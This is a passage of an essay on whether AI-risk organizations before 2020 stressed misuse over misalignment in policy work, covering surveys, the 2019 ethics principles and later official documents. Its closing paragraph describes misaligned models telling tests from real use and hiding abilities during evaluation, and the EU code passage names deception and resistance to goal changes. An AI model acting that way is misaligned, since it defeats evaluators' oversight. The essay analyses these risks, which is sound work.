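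Researchers often wrote as if they expected objections. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), a chapter first drafted in 2016, called superintelligent AI a "speculative prospect" in the first sentence of its abstract. Dafoe began *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for machine-learning researchers, by correcting the "common misunderstanding" that anyone who talked about a technology's risks must think that it did more harm than good, or that the risks were probable. He meant only that paying attention to the risks could reduce them.

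In 2020 Dafoe wrote that the superintelligence perspective was "often the target of criticism" from people who thought it assumed too much about what advanced AI would be like. This is ordinary disagreement, which a researcher could take seriously without being embarrassed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had also given a scientific reason for setting extreme scenarios aside.

The organizations knew about the ridicule, but the claim that it drove them towards misuse is still mostly inferred. They could also avoid ridicule without changing the subject to misuse, by explaining misalignment with small examples. Brundage's guide described an AI system that is given the goal of making money and turns out to break the law. Clark told Congress about the robot that pulled a table towards itself.

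### What Americans thought

FHI's own researchers collected some evidence about how the public would react. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov from 6 to 14 June 2018 and reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. YouGov selected the 2,000 from 2,387 people it interviewed, so that together they resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education.

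Each person considered five "governance challenges" chosen at random from a list of 13, so about 770 people judged each challenge. They estimated how likely each one was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, in the United States and around the world. They also rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage each one carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The table shows the results for seven challenges, with ranks based on likelihood multiplied by importance.

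| Challenge | Likelihood in the US | Importance | US rank | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 | 1st | 1st |
| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 | 2nd | Joint 2nd |
| Fake and harmful content online | 69% | 2.53 | 3rd | Joint 2nd |
| Cyber attacks | 66% | 2.59 | 4th | Joint 2nd |
| Value alignment | 60% | 2.55 | 7th | 5th |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 2.58 | 11th | 7th |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 2.47 | 13th | 13th |

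"Value alignment" was the survey's term for preventing misalignment. Respondents read that AI systems, while doing what people had programmed them to do, might unintentionally make decisions against their users' values, "such as physically harming people". They ranked this in the middle of the list, above autonomous weapons. On importance alone it came sixth, slightly ahead of fake content online. But Americans thought everything on the list was important, and the average scores for importance ran only from 2.47 to 2.62, so the order means little.

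People gave the lowest importance score to "critical AI systems failure", although it covered failures or accidents in armed forces or infrastructure that might kill at least 10% of humanity. In a later paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) cautioned against concluding that people cared less about mass death than about injuries to individuals. They thought people had given lower importance scores to problems that seemed unlikely. A campaigner could reasonably have inferred that Americans would listen to a modest account of misalignment but be a little more doubtful about a catastrophe.

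Other answers were less reassuring for AI-risk organizations. On a separate list of 15 global risks, people rated harm from AI and harm from synthetic biology as the least likely, both at 45%. Yet the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would be better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten years. About 12% expected such machines to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 22% expected them to be bad on balance. These answers are surprisingly gloomy compared with the White House's view that general AI was at least decades away.

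The survey provides little direct evidence about ridicule. It introduced every problem in a serious tone, often with the words "some worry", and people answering alone at a computer had no reason to laugh for the benefit of colleagues. Reporters and scientific advisers were also more likely than the general public to embarrass an official. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later survey that put the same 13 challenges to AI researchers, found considerable overlap with the public's answers. Researchers and the public both ranked data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of autonomous vehicles among the five most important.

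The survey results came out in January 2019, so they cannot explain FLI's 2015 letter or the malicious-use report. Brundage and Clark had given feedback on the survey, so by the time OpenAI announced GPT-2, they may have known that Americans worried a good deal about fake content online. This may have influenced the announcement, but that is a guess.

### Fear of starting a race

Governments that were told AGI would bring enormous power might decide to build it first. Dafoe wrote in his 2018 agenda that misaligned superhuman AI was probably a much greater risk if laboratories and countries were racing. He hoped the right arrangements would reassure groups so that they did not "act out of fear". His table of contents also listed "securitization", which means treating a technology as a matter of national security.

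Researchers at FHI considered how their own words might affect an AI arms race. In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe told respondents that the United States and China were beginning such a race, then gave some of them one of three short news articles. One urged America to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for everyone's good instead of destroying civilization. Only the article on the risks of a race changed respondents' views about policy, slightly reducing their support for military spending on AI. Zhang and Dafoe also warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions.

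The most direct statement about withholding information came from Clark in February 2019. He thought the AI community was perhaps talking too little to armed forces, "out of a reasonable hypothesis" that information could leak to them, and he acknowledged "a lot of information hazard there", meaning that true information could do harm by spreading. But he mentioned the worry to argue against silence. He feared that the United States and China would one day build swarms of autonomous drones, and that no officer would want to hear AI researchers' ideas about safety because the researchers had treated armed forces as enemies.

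Clark also called the politicization of AI very significant and mentioned employees' protests at Google and a Senate bill on fake images. He did not describe politicization as something to prevent. He expected large changes as governments realized that AI was unlike a normal industry.

Dafoe's 2020 essay also discussed the dangers of a race, but he did not write that he or his colleagues had kept quiet about AGI to prevent one. The worry about a race was real and well documented. That it led people to keep quiet is an inference, and their actions are evidence against it. Dafoe told security scholars at Stanford that there was "no apparent ceiling to AI capabilities", and Brockman told Congress that a military race could push a country into using AGI too early. People determined not to give governments the idea of racing would have avoided both audiences.

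### Partners and money

Open Philanthropy was FHI's most important funder and could have influenced what FHI worked on. Dafoe's agenda took its idea of transformative AI from a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe also thanked Karnofsky for his contribution. The definition covers any change that large, whatever its cause, so it could include one caused by a dictator with obedient AI as well as one caused by a misaligned system. A funder who thought in these terms might well fund work on misuse.

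Such a funder is unlikely to have pushed FHI away from AGI, though. Dafoe wrote that his agenda focused on extreme risks because he was addressing scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who "prioritize addressing extreme stakes". If donors had determined the subject of FHI's policy work, it should have dealt more with misalignment. The survey's funders were Good Ventures (the main source of Open Philanthropy's money) and a fund for work on the ethics and governance of AI. The questions covered misalignment, but also biased hiring, privacy and unemployment.

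Funding may have indirectly encouraged concrete topics. Dafoe complained in 2020 that researchers have "grant incentives to tell a compelling, concrete, narrative" about the value of their planned work. Such a narrative is easier to tell about a study of fraudulent emails than about years of thinking about an institution nobody can yet design. However, he was describing research in general and did not apply the point to FHI's choice of subjects.

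Partners probably influenced the emphasis more than funders did. FLI joined a campaign whose goal was already set. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had 26 authors, who would have found it harder to agree about AGI than about misuse, though nobody seems to have given that difficulty as a reason for choosing misuse.

OpenAI was also an awkward partner because a campaign about misalignment would have had to discuss the laboratories building the systems, whereas a focus on misuse puts much of the blame on criminals and hostile states. *What just happened?* describes an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" among alignment researchers. Its author, who joined OpenAI in 2021, once downvoted a critical post, apparently for fear that the community would alienate the company. But this admission concerns researchers and laboratories, and it comes years later. Showing that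 FHI or CSER avoided misalignment in front of governments to protect OpenAI would require evidence from 2018, and OpenAI itself raised the subject in Congress that June.

### Scope, emphasis and concealment

The emphasis was deliberate in the weakest sense of the word, since organizations chose to limit some documents to one subject. FHI, CSER and OpenAI did this in the malicious-use report and explained the limits in its section on scope. FLI did it in the July 2015 letter, and OpenAI did it again when it announced GPT-2. But every document leaves something out, so these choices show very little about strategy.

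A stronger claim is that an organization chose, over time, to emphasize misuse or weapons because of the effect on its audience. The best evidence for this concerns OpenAI, whose staff openly discussed the norm they wanted GPT-2 to establish and the press coverage they hoped for. Its statements to Congress also changed with the audience and the topic of the hearing.

The evidence about FHI concerns individuals more than the institution. Brundage recommended near-term work as preparation. Dafoe put near-term challenges first when addressing security scholars and extreme risks first when addressing philanthropists, and he and Zhang tested messages on the public. These researchers clearly thought about framing, but no published plan shows that FHI decided as an institution to lead with misuse.

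For FLI, the date of the evidence matters. Aguirre did not describe the precedent for AGI as a motive until 2020. The letters and speeches from 2015 to 2018 show how FLI and Russell chose arguments within the campaign, but they are weaker evidence about why FLI joined it. Little is known about CSER's role beyond its part in choosing the workshop's subject. MIRI did the opposite of what the strategy would have required.

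Concealing a motive would be much more serious than choosing what to emphasize, but the evidence suggests that FHI and OpenAI did not conceal theirs. FHI's governance centre, GovAI, listed the malicious-use report and a paper on policy for superintelligent AI together in its 2018 annual report. Dafoe published an agenda that mentioned human extinction in its first few pages. Clark's testimony to Congress concentrated on misuse, but OpenAI submitted its Charter, which discusses AGI, along with it.

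The suspicion is more reasonable for FLI, because its weapons letter contained no hint of a motive that Aguirre later described. But FLI's interest in AGI was public, and it had to write a letter that other people could sign. If it had told governments that a ban would be useful practice for controlling AGI, it would have attributed that motive to thousands of researchers who may never have considered it.

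Private emails or minutes could still change this judgement, for example if they showed staff agreeing to deny an interest in AGI when officials asked. The closest public test of this is Brockman's 2016 appearance before the Senate, where he steered senators towards nearer-term problems but did not deny that general AI was possible.

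## What the emphasis cost and what it gained

Talking mostly about misuse could have done harm even if nobody concealed anything. Officials might have written rules that ignored misalignment, or come to distrust the people who raised it later. The size of any harm depends on what AI-risk organizations would have achieved if they had emphasized misalignment. They had small staffs, and governments thought AGI was decades away, so a campaign about misalignment might have failed.

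### The principles of 2019

Two influential sets of AI principles appeared in the spring of 2019. If policymakers had heard only about misuse, one would expect the principles to cover criminals and hackers but omit systems that pursue the wrong goals.

A group of 52 experts wrote a set of AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. They published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments through a consultation, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

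A footnote in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) explicitly addressed misalignment. It described an AGI that, without supervision, builds a more powerful successor, which then builds another. Such a system "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully put those values in, because nothing would guarantee that its goals would persist through the process.

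The experts may have picked up this idea from AI-risk organizations. They drew on a review of six sets of principles, including FLI's Asilomar Principles. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER and FLI, was one of the 52 experts.

But the members could not agree about long-term concerns. They described that part of the draft as "highly controversial" and asked the public for advice. In the final version, they cut it to a short passage that recommended assessing such concerns regularly and noted that many people thought AGI and superintelligence unrealistic. They had been bolder in the draft about lethal autonomous weapons, supporting the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position.

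It is hard to blame the emphasis on misuse for what the final guidelines left out, because the experts had seen the argument about AGI and disagreed about whether to take it seriously. More advocacy might have won over a few members, but it might also have hardened the opposition.

The draft contained a misunderstanding that more explanation could have corrected. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that all current AI needs trained people "to precisely specify its targets", and it discussed loss of alignment only in connection with machines that redesign themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had shown two years earlier that a precise target can still be the wrong one, using the example of a robot that hid messes from itself. Anyone who learned about misalignment from the draft would have thought it was a problem for the distant future. AI-risk organizations could have done more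 to explain such ordinary examples, so their emphasis on misuse and autonomous weapons may have contributed to the misunderstanding.

The final guidelines did address some of the practical consequences. Developers were to make systems behave reliably as intended, keep them under human oversight, and consider both unintended uses and abuse by malicious actors.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. They called for systems that remain safe in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse", and for safeguards that let people make decisions. But the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", which made it awkward even to describe a system that had learned a goal nobody gave it.

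In 2023 the OECD changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives". A year later it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves in undesired ways. The gap lasted four or five years, and the principles were not binding. Some governments may have been slower to think about misalignment as a result, but the delay probably mattered much less than their belief that AGI was far off.

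### Few proposals ready in 2023

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, newspapers and heads of government were discussing AI risk. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a longtime reader of LessWrong, an online forum where people had discussed misalignment for years, asked why nobody had prepared for this and why there had been no "battle plans in the basement of the pentagon". The reader imagined a decade of media training, simple explanations for people at every level of education, and policy advocates with contacts in government. The reader even thought twenty years would have been long enough to train a generation of sympathizers and get them into important jobs.

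Some of this had already happened. One person pointed out in reply that Jason Matheny had co-chaired the task force behind the US government's 2016 strategic plan for AI research, and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. Rob Miles had been explaining alignment on YouTube since 2017, and the journalist Kelsey Piper had been writing for Vox since 2018.

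Another commenter, who had spent about a year and a half in Washington, knew 10 to 20 people there who worked on AI policy and had met around 100 others. Most had started before 2022 and had ordinary jobs in think tanks or government. Few spent much time on LessWrong, which helps explain why the questioner had not noticed them.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had prepared too, but only from 2022, when he began to expect a sharp rise in interest. He cut back his technical research, ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk, and began writing an overview of catastrophic risks for general readers. He also held back one finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. Some LessWrong users disliked the competition because they thought it was too much like political advocacy.

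People most often explained the gaps by saying that the field had been tiny. Someone who had worked at FHI gave an example in a comment on *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*. Around 2019, people there discussed the growing hostility between AI ethics researchers, who worked on issues such as bias and privacy, and AI safety researchers. The commenter expected a public fight once worries about AI became mainstream, and suggested bringing people from each side to the other's conferences. Nobody had time to organize it. The commenter recalled dozens of topics at FHI that deserved a whole organization but got only about a fifth of a junior person's working week.

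If people were that scarce, working on misuse would have left them less time for misalignment, which would be a real loss. But the FHI commenter said the tasks that came first were research on AI, summer schools, and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book about existential risk, and did not list misuse among them. The commenter still thought the book was the better use of Ord's time, because people at the UN had read it and begun to think about risks from AI.

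Another explanation was that many people worried about AI in the early 2000s had expected a brilliant programmer to build AGI in a basement, and thought it would then improve itself very quickly. Lobbying governments would have been little use against a programmer nobody could identify. One commenter thought this expectation had played a part but was not the main factor, since it had become less common in recent years. According to another commenter, people at MIRI and on LessWrong had also actively resisted efforts at mass persuasion, apparently because they feared attracting a large following that could not argue carefully.

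The lack of proposals was partly a failure of timing. In a reply that appears to be his, Rohin Shah wrote that he had expected the community's demands to grow gradually as more people became convinced. Public opinion instead changed so suddenly that he wished more "huge asks" had been ready. But proposals can also go out of date. One 2019 list of concrete policies recommended that Britain set up a think tank inside government, pay for outside research on AI safety, and build a system for sharing safety data. By 2022 its author was very unsure about paying for the research and saw no great need for the system.

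One commenter rejected the question's premise, arguing that existential risk from AI had become a semi-respectable concern, that many leading researchers had endorsed it, and that Britain was spending millions of pounds on AI safety. The commenter credited this to two decades of groundwork, and thought only someone who wanted strict international treaties could call the result a complete failure. This is a fair description of 2023, but it sets a low standard, because governments can take a risk seriously and still have no good policy to adopt.

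By spring 2023, people calling for a pause in AI development demanded measures that included independent audits, control over access to computing power, legal liability, and protection against leaks of AI models. The 2018 report on malicious use had already discussed precedents for some of these, such as tracking computing hardware and preventing people from copying trained systems. Work on misuse seems to have made the field better prepared in these areas.

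### Speaking of one risk while fearing another

People who ask for a policy for one reason, while caring mainly about another, may lose the trust of officials who find out. Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gave the clearest warning about this in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, published in the AI policy publication Transformer in November 2025. Governments had lost interest in AI safety since Britain held its AI Safety Summit in 2023. A later summit in the series, held in Paris in early 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance told attendees that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

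Whittlestone suggested looking for policies that also serve goals governments already have. For example, using AI to help scientists develop vaccines could appeal to ministers who want economic growth, while also protecting people against pathogens designed with AI. But she insisted that the overlap be genuine and that nobody "shoehorn in" safety policies "under false pretenses".

She was giving advice for the future and did not accuse anyone of having done this before 2020. Still, her distinction can be applied to the older cases by asking whether a policy would make sense to someone who cared only about its stated purpose. The malicious-use report's recommendations clearly would, because a government worried about fraud and hacking could follow them without thinking about AGI. OpenAI gave its second reason for withholding GPT-2 on the day of the announcement. FLI's campaign is less clear,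 because Aguirre did not publicly describe it as a rehearsal for AGI until 2020. But a ban on small antipersonnel drones would protect civilians even if governments learned nothing about AGI from it, so people who signed the letter for that reason were not misled about what they were supporting.

Some advocates hoped that American Republicans would be friendlier to AI safety if it was called AI security. In 2025 Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued that officials would soon notice the same people making the same demands, and that advocates would need to change what they asked for before changing the name. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* was more favourable to renaming. It called Britain's decision to present its safety work as "security" a sensible way to make the subject less partisan.

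Leicht's objection applies poorly to the years before 2020. He was criticizing the relabeling of an old agenda, whereas the malicious-use report set out a different agenda. He also traced the distrust to recent politics. Republicans associated AI safety with regulation under President Biden, and anyone could look up which side an expert had taken over SB 1047, a disputed California bill on AI safety. He did not mention letters or reports from before 2020.

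A reader of Leicht's post suggested a historical parallel that points to a subtler danger. In the 1950s, some American scientists opposed nuclear testing for moral reasons. They found that to influence policy they had to accept nuclear deterrence rather than question it. Other scientists with equally good credentials then disputed whether a test ban would work, and the public came to see scientists in general as less objective. The terms of the national security debate had limited what the scientists could say, though nobody had lied. An AI researcher who gets policymakers to listen by warning about hostile states may similarly find it hard to argue later that America should slow down.

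Leaving out the main reason for a policy can also make the policy fragile, because an official who adopts a rule without hearing the reason for it will struggle to defend it when someone powerful finds it inconvenient. Recently, about ten civil society organizations sent a joint document to an international consultation without naming any specific risk from AI. Most of them had publicly backed limits on dangerous AI, but they worried that an official who disagreed about one risk would ignore the whole document. The pre-2020 organizations ran less risk of ending up with fragile rules, if only because they asked governments for so few.

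There is no known example of an official who distrusted these organizations because they had talked about misuse before 2020. Such distrust might leave little public evidence, since officials do not usually announce whom they have stopped listening to. But the evidence so far supports a warning about future conduct better than a claim about past damage.

### What officials came to worry about

Some campaigners complained in 2026 that policymakers still worried about the wrong risks. One, who briefs officials in Europe, had often met people in charge of AI policy who had never discussed losing control of AI. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, had made it easier to discuss cyberattacks. But the officials tended not to move on to other risks, and some asked whether it was all hype.

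Some figures support the complaint. A search of 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance found that about 7% raised concerns related to loss of control, and under 1% discussed extinction or something comparable. About 40 members of the US Congress, roughly 7% of the total, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, though only a handful had done so by early 2023.

If officials readily discuss hacking but go no further, that is evidence against the hope that misuse would introduce them to misalignment. An official can worry about hackers for years without asking what an AI system might do when nobody has told it to attack anything. People who used misuse to introduce the subject would have needed to come back and explain misalignment.

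Official documents are more encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories are close to the ones Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019, which were misuse, accidents and structure. The report includes loss of control among the malfunctions. According to the report, existing systems lack the abilities needed for such scenarios but are improving in relevant ways, and there is wide disagreement about how likely the scenarios are.

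The European Union went further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it published in July 2025. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security must assess four kinds of large-scale risk from their most capable models:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
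- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

The code lists misalignment with human intent or values as a possible source of the last risk, along with deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The other three risks still mostly involve people misusing a model. But in 2018 European experts could not agree on whether to worry about a footnote on misalignment, and within seven years companies were being asked to test for it under a European code, so anything officials had learned from the malicious-use report did not prevent this change.

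Leicht's account of 2023 is another reason to doubt that the earlier work fixed officials' ideas. He wrote that safety advocates succeeded that year because policymakers knew little about AI and admitted it, so advocates were framing the issue "on a blank piece of paper". Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met several prominent advocates before his government founded its AI Safety Institute and held the summit. If Leicht is right, the warnings about misuse from 2018 cannot have influenced policymakers much. He may have exaggerated, since members of Congress had quoted the malicious-use report five years earlier. But many of those who made the decisions in 2023 were new to the subject.

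Officials also had good reasons of their own to worry about misuse. Criminals were already using AI for fraud, and hacking campaigns cause visible damage. Officials would probably have paid more attention to these harms than to loss of control even if FHI and CSER had never held their workshop.

Experiments on public opinion offer indirect evidence about whether attention to one AI risk reduces concern about another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.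 In general, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

These results make it less plausible that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI risks. They also suggest that AI-risk organizations could have said more about catastrophe without making the public care less about misuse. But the researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, whereas the complaint about the pre-2020 organizations is that talk of misuse distracted officials from misalignment. Talk of misuse might have had that effect even if talk of catastrophe doesn't distract people from present harms.

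Officials also differ from people answering a survey, who can worry about two things at once without having to choose between them. A committee with time for two hearings on AI a year has to choose its subjects, and a minister's staff may have room for only one page on AI. Years of briefings could also have effects that a few headlines do not. So the experiments can't show whether work on misuse took hearings, staff or money away from misalignment before 2020.

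### People, contacts and methods

The clearest gain was a group of people well placed to influence policy. Matheny had worked at FHI before he joined the government, and by 2023 he headed the RAND Corporation, which advises the US military and other parts of government. The people whom the Washington commenter knew were in a position to comment on new rules once the public became interested. On this view, Dafoe was right that much of the value of early governance research would come from experts whom leaders already trusted.

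However, the emphasis on misuse may not deserve much of the credit. Matheny's work on the federal strategic plan came before the Oxford workshop. *The Precipice* discussed existential risk openly, and people at the UN still read it. These examples suggest that people could gain influence by doing serious policy work on AI, whether or not they emphasized misuse. The malicious-use report probably helped some of its authors get invitations, since it gave Clark something to summarize for Congress, but nobody can say how many they would have received without it.

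AI-risk organizations also gained practice working with security specialists, such as those at the Oxford workshop. These contacts became more useful as governments began to treat advanced AI as a national security issue. The weapons campaign may have made some American officials less friendly, but that is as hard to demonstrate as the benefit of the security contacts.

Working with security institutions has affected policy in ways that could help or hurt. According to the Washington commenter, people there had been very interested in limiting China's access to advanced chips and had some direct successes. The commenter saw control over chips as a precondition for closer American oversight of how companies build and use AI. Such control could one day help governments limit the training of dangerous systems. But China may see the restrictions as a reason to race. Leicht asked whether safety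 advocates who supported such measures had stopped worrying about races, which many of them used to consider one of the greatest dangers.

Methods for dealing with misuse have turned out to be useful against misalignment as well. A team that measures how well a model can hack for a criminal also learns something about what the model could do if it acted on its own. The malicious-use report recommended red teaming, and OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-2 while it was deciding what to release. The EU's code now asks developers to evaluate models for loss of control through much the same process as for cyberattacks. Whittlestone cites government monitoring of AI capabilities, such as the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, as serving both safety and national security.

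Methods for testing misuse only partly transfer to misalignment. To test for misuse, an evaluator can ask a model for help with an attack and see how good the help is. To test for misalignment, the evaluator needs to know what the model would do without being asked, including when it thinks nobody is watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use. Unlike a chatbot that a criminal misuses, a misaligned system might have a reason to hide its abilities, so it could behave well throughout its evaluation and badly afterwards. Evaluators who had worked on misuse therefore had to develop new tests, although laboratories were already willing to let them in and officials already understood why testing mattered.
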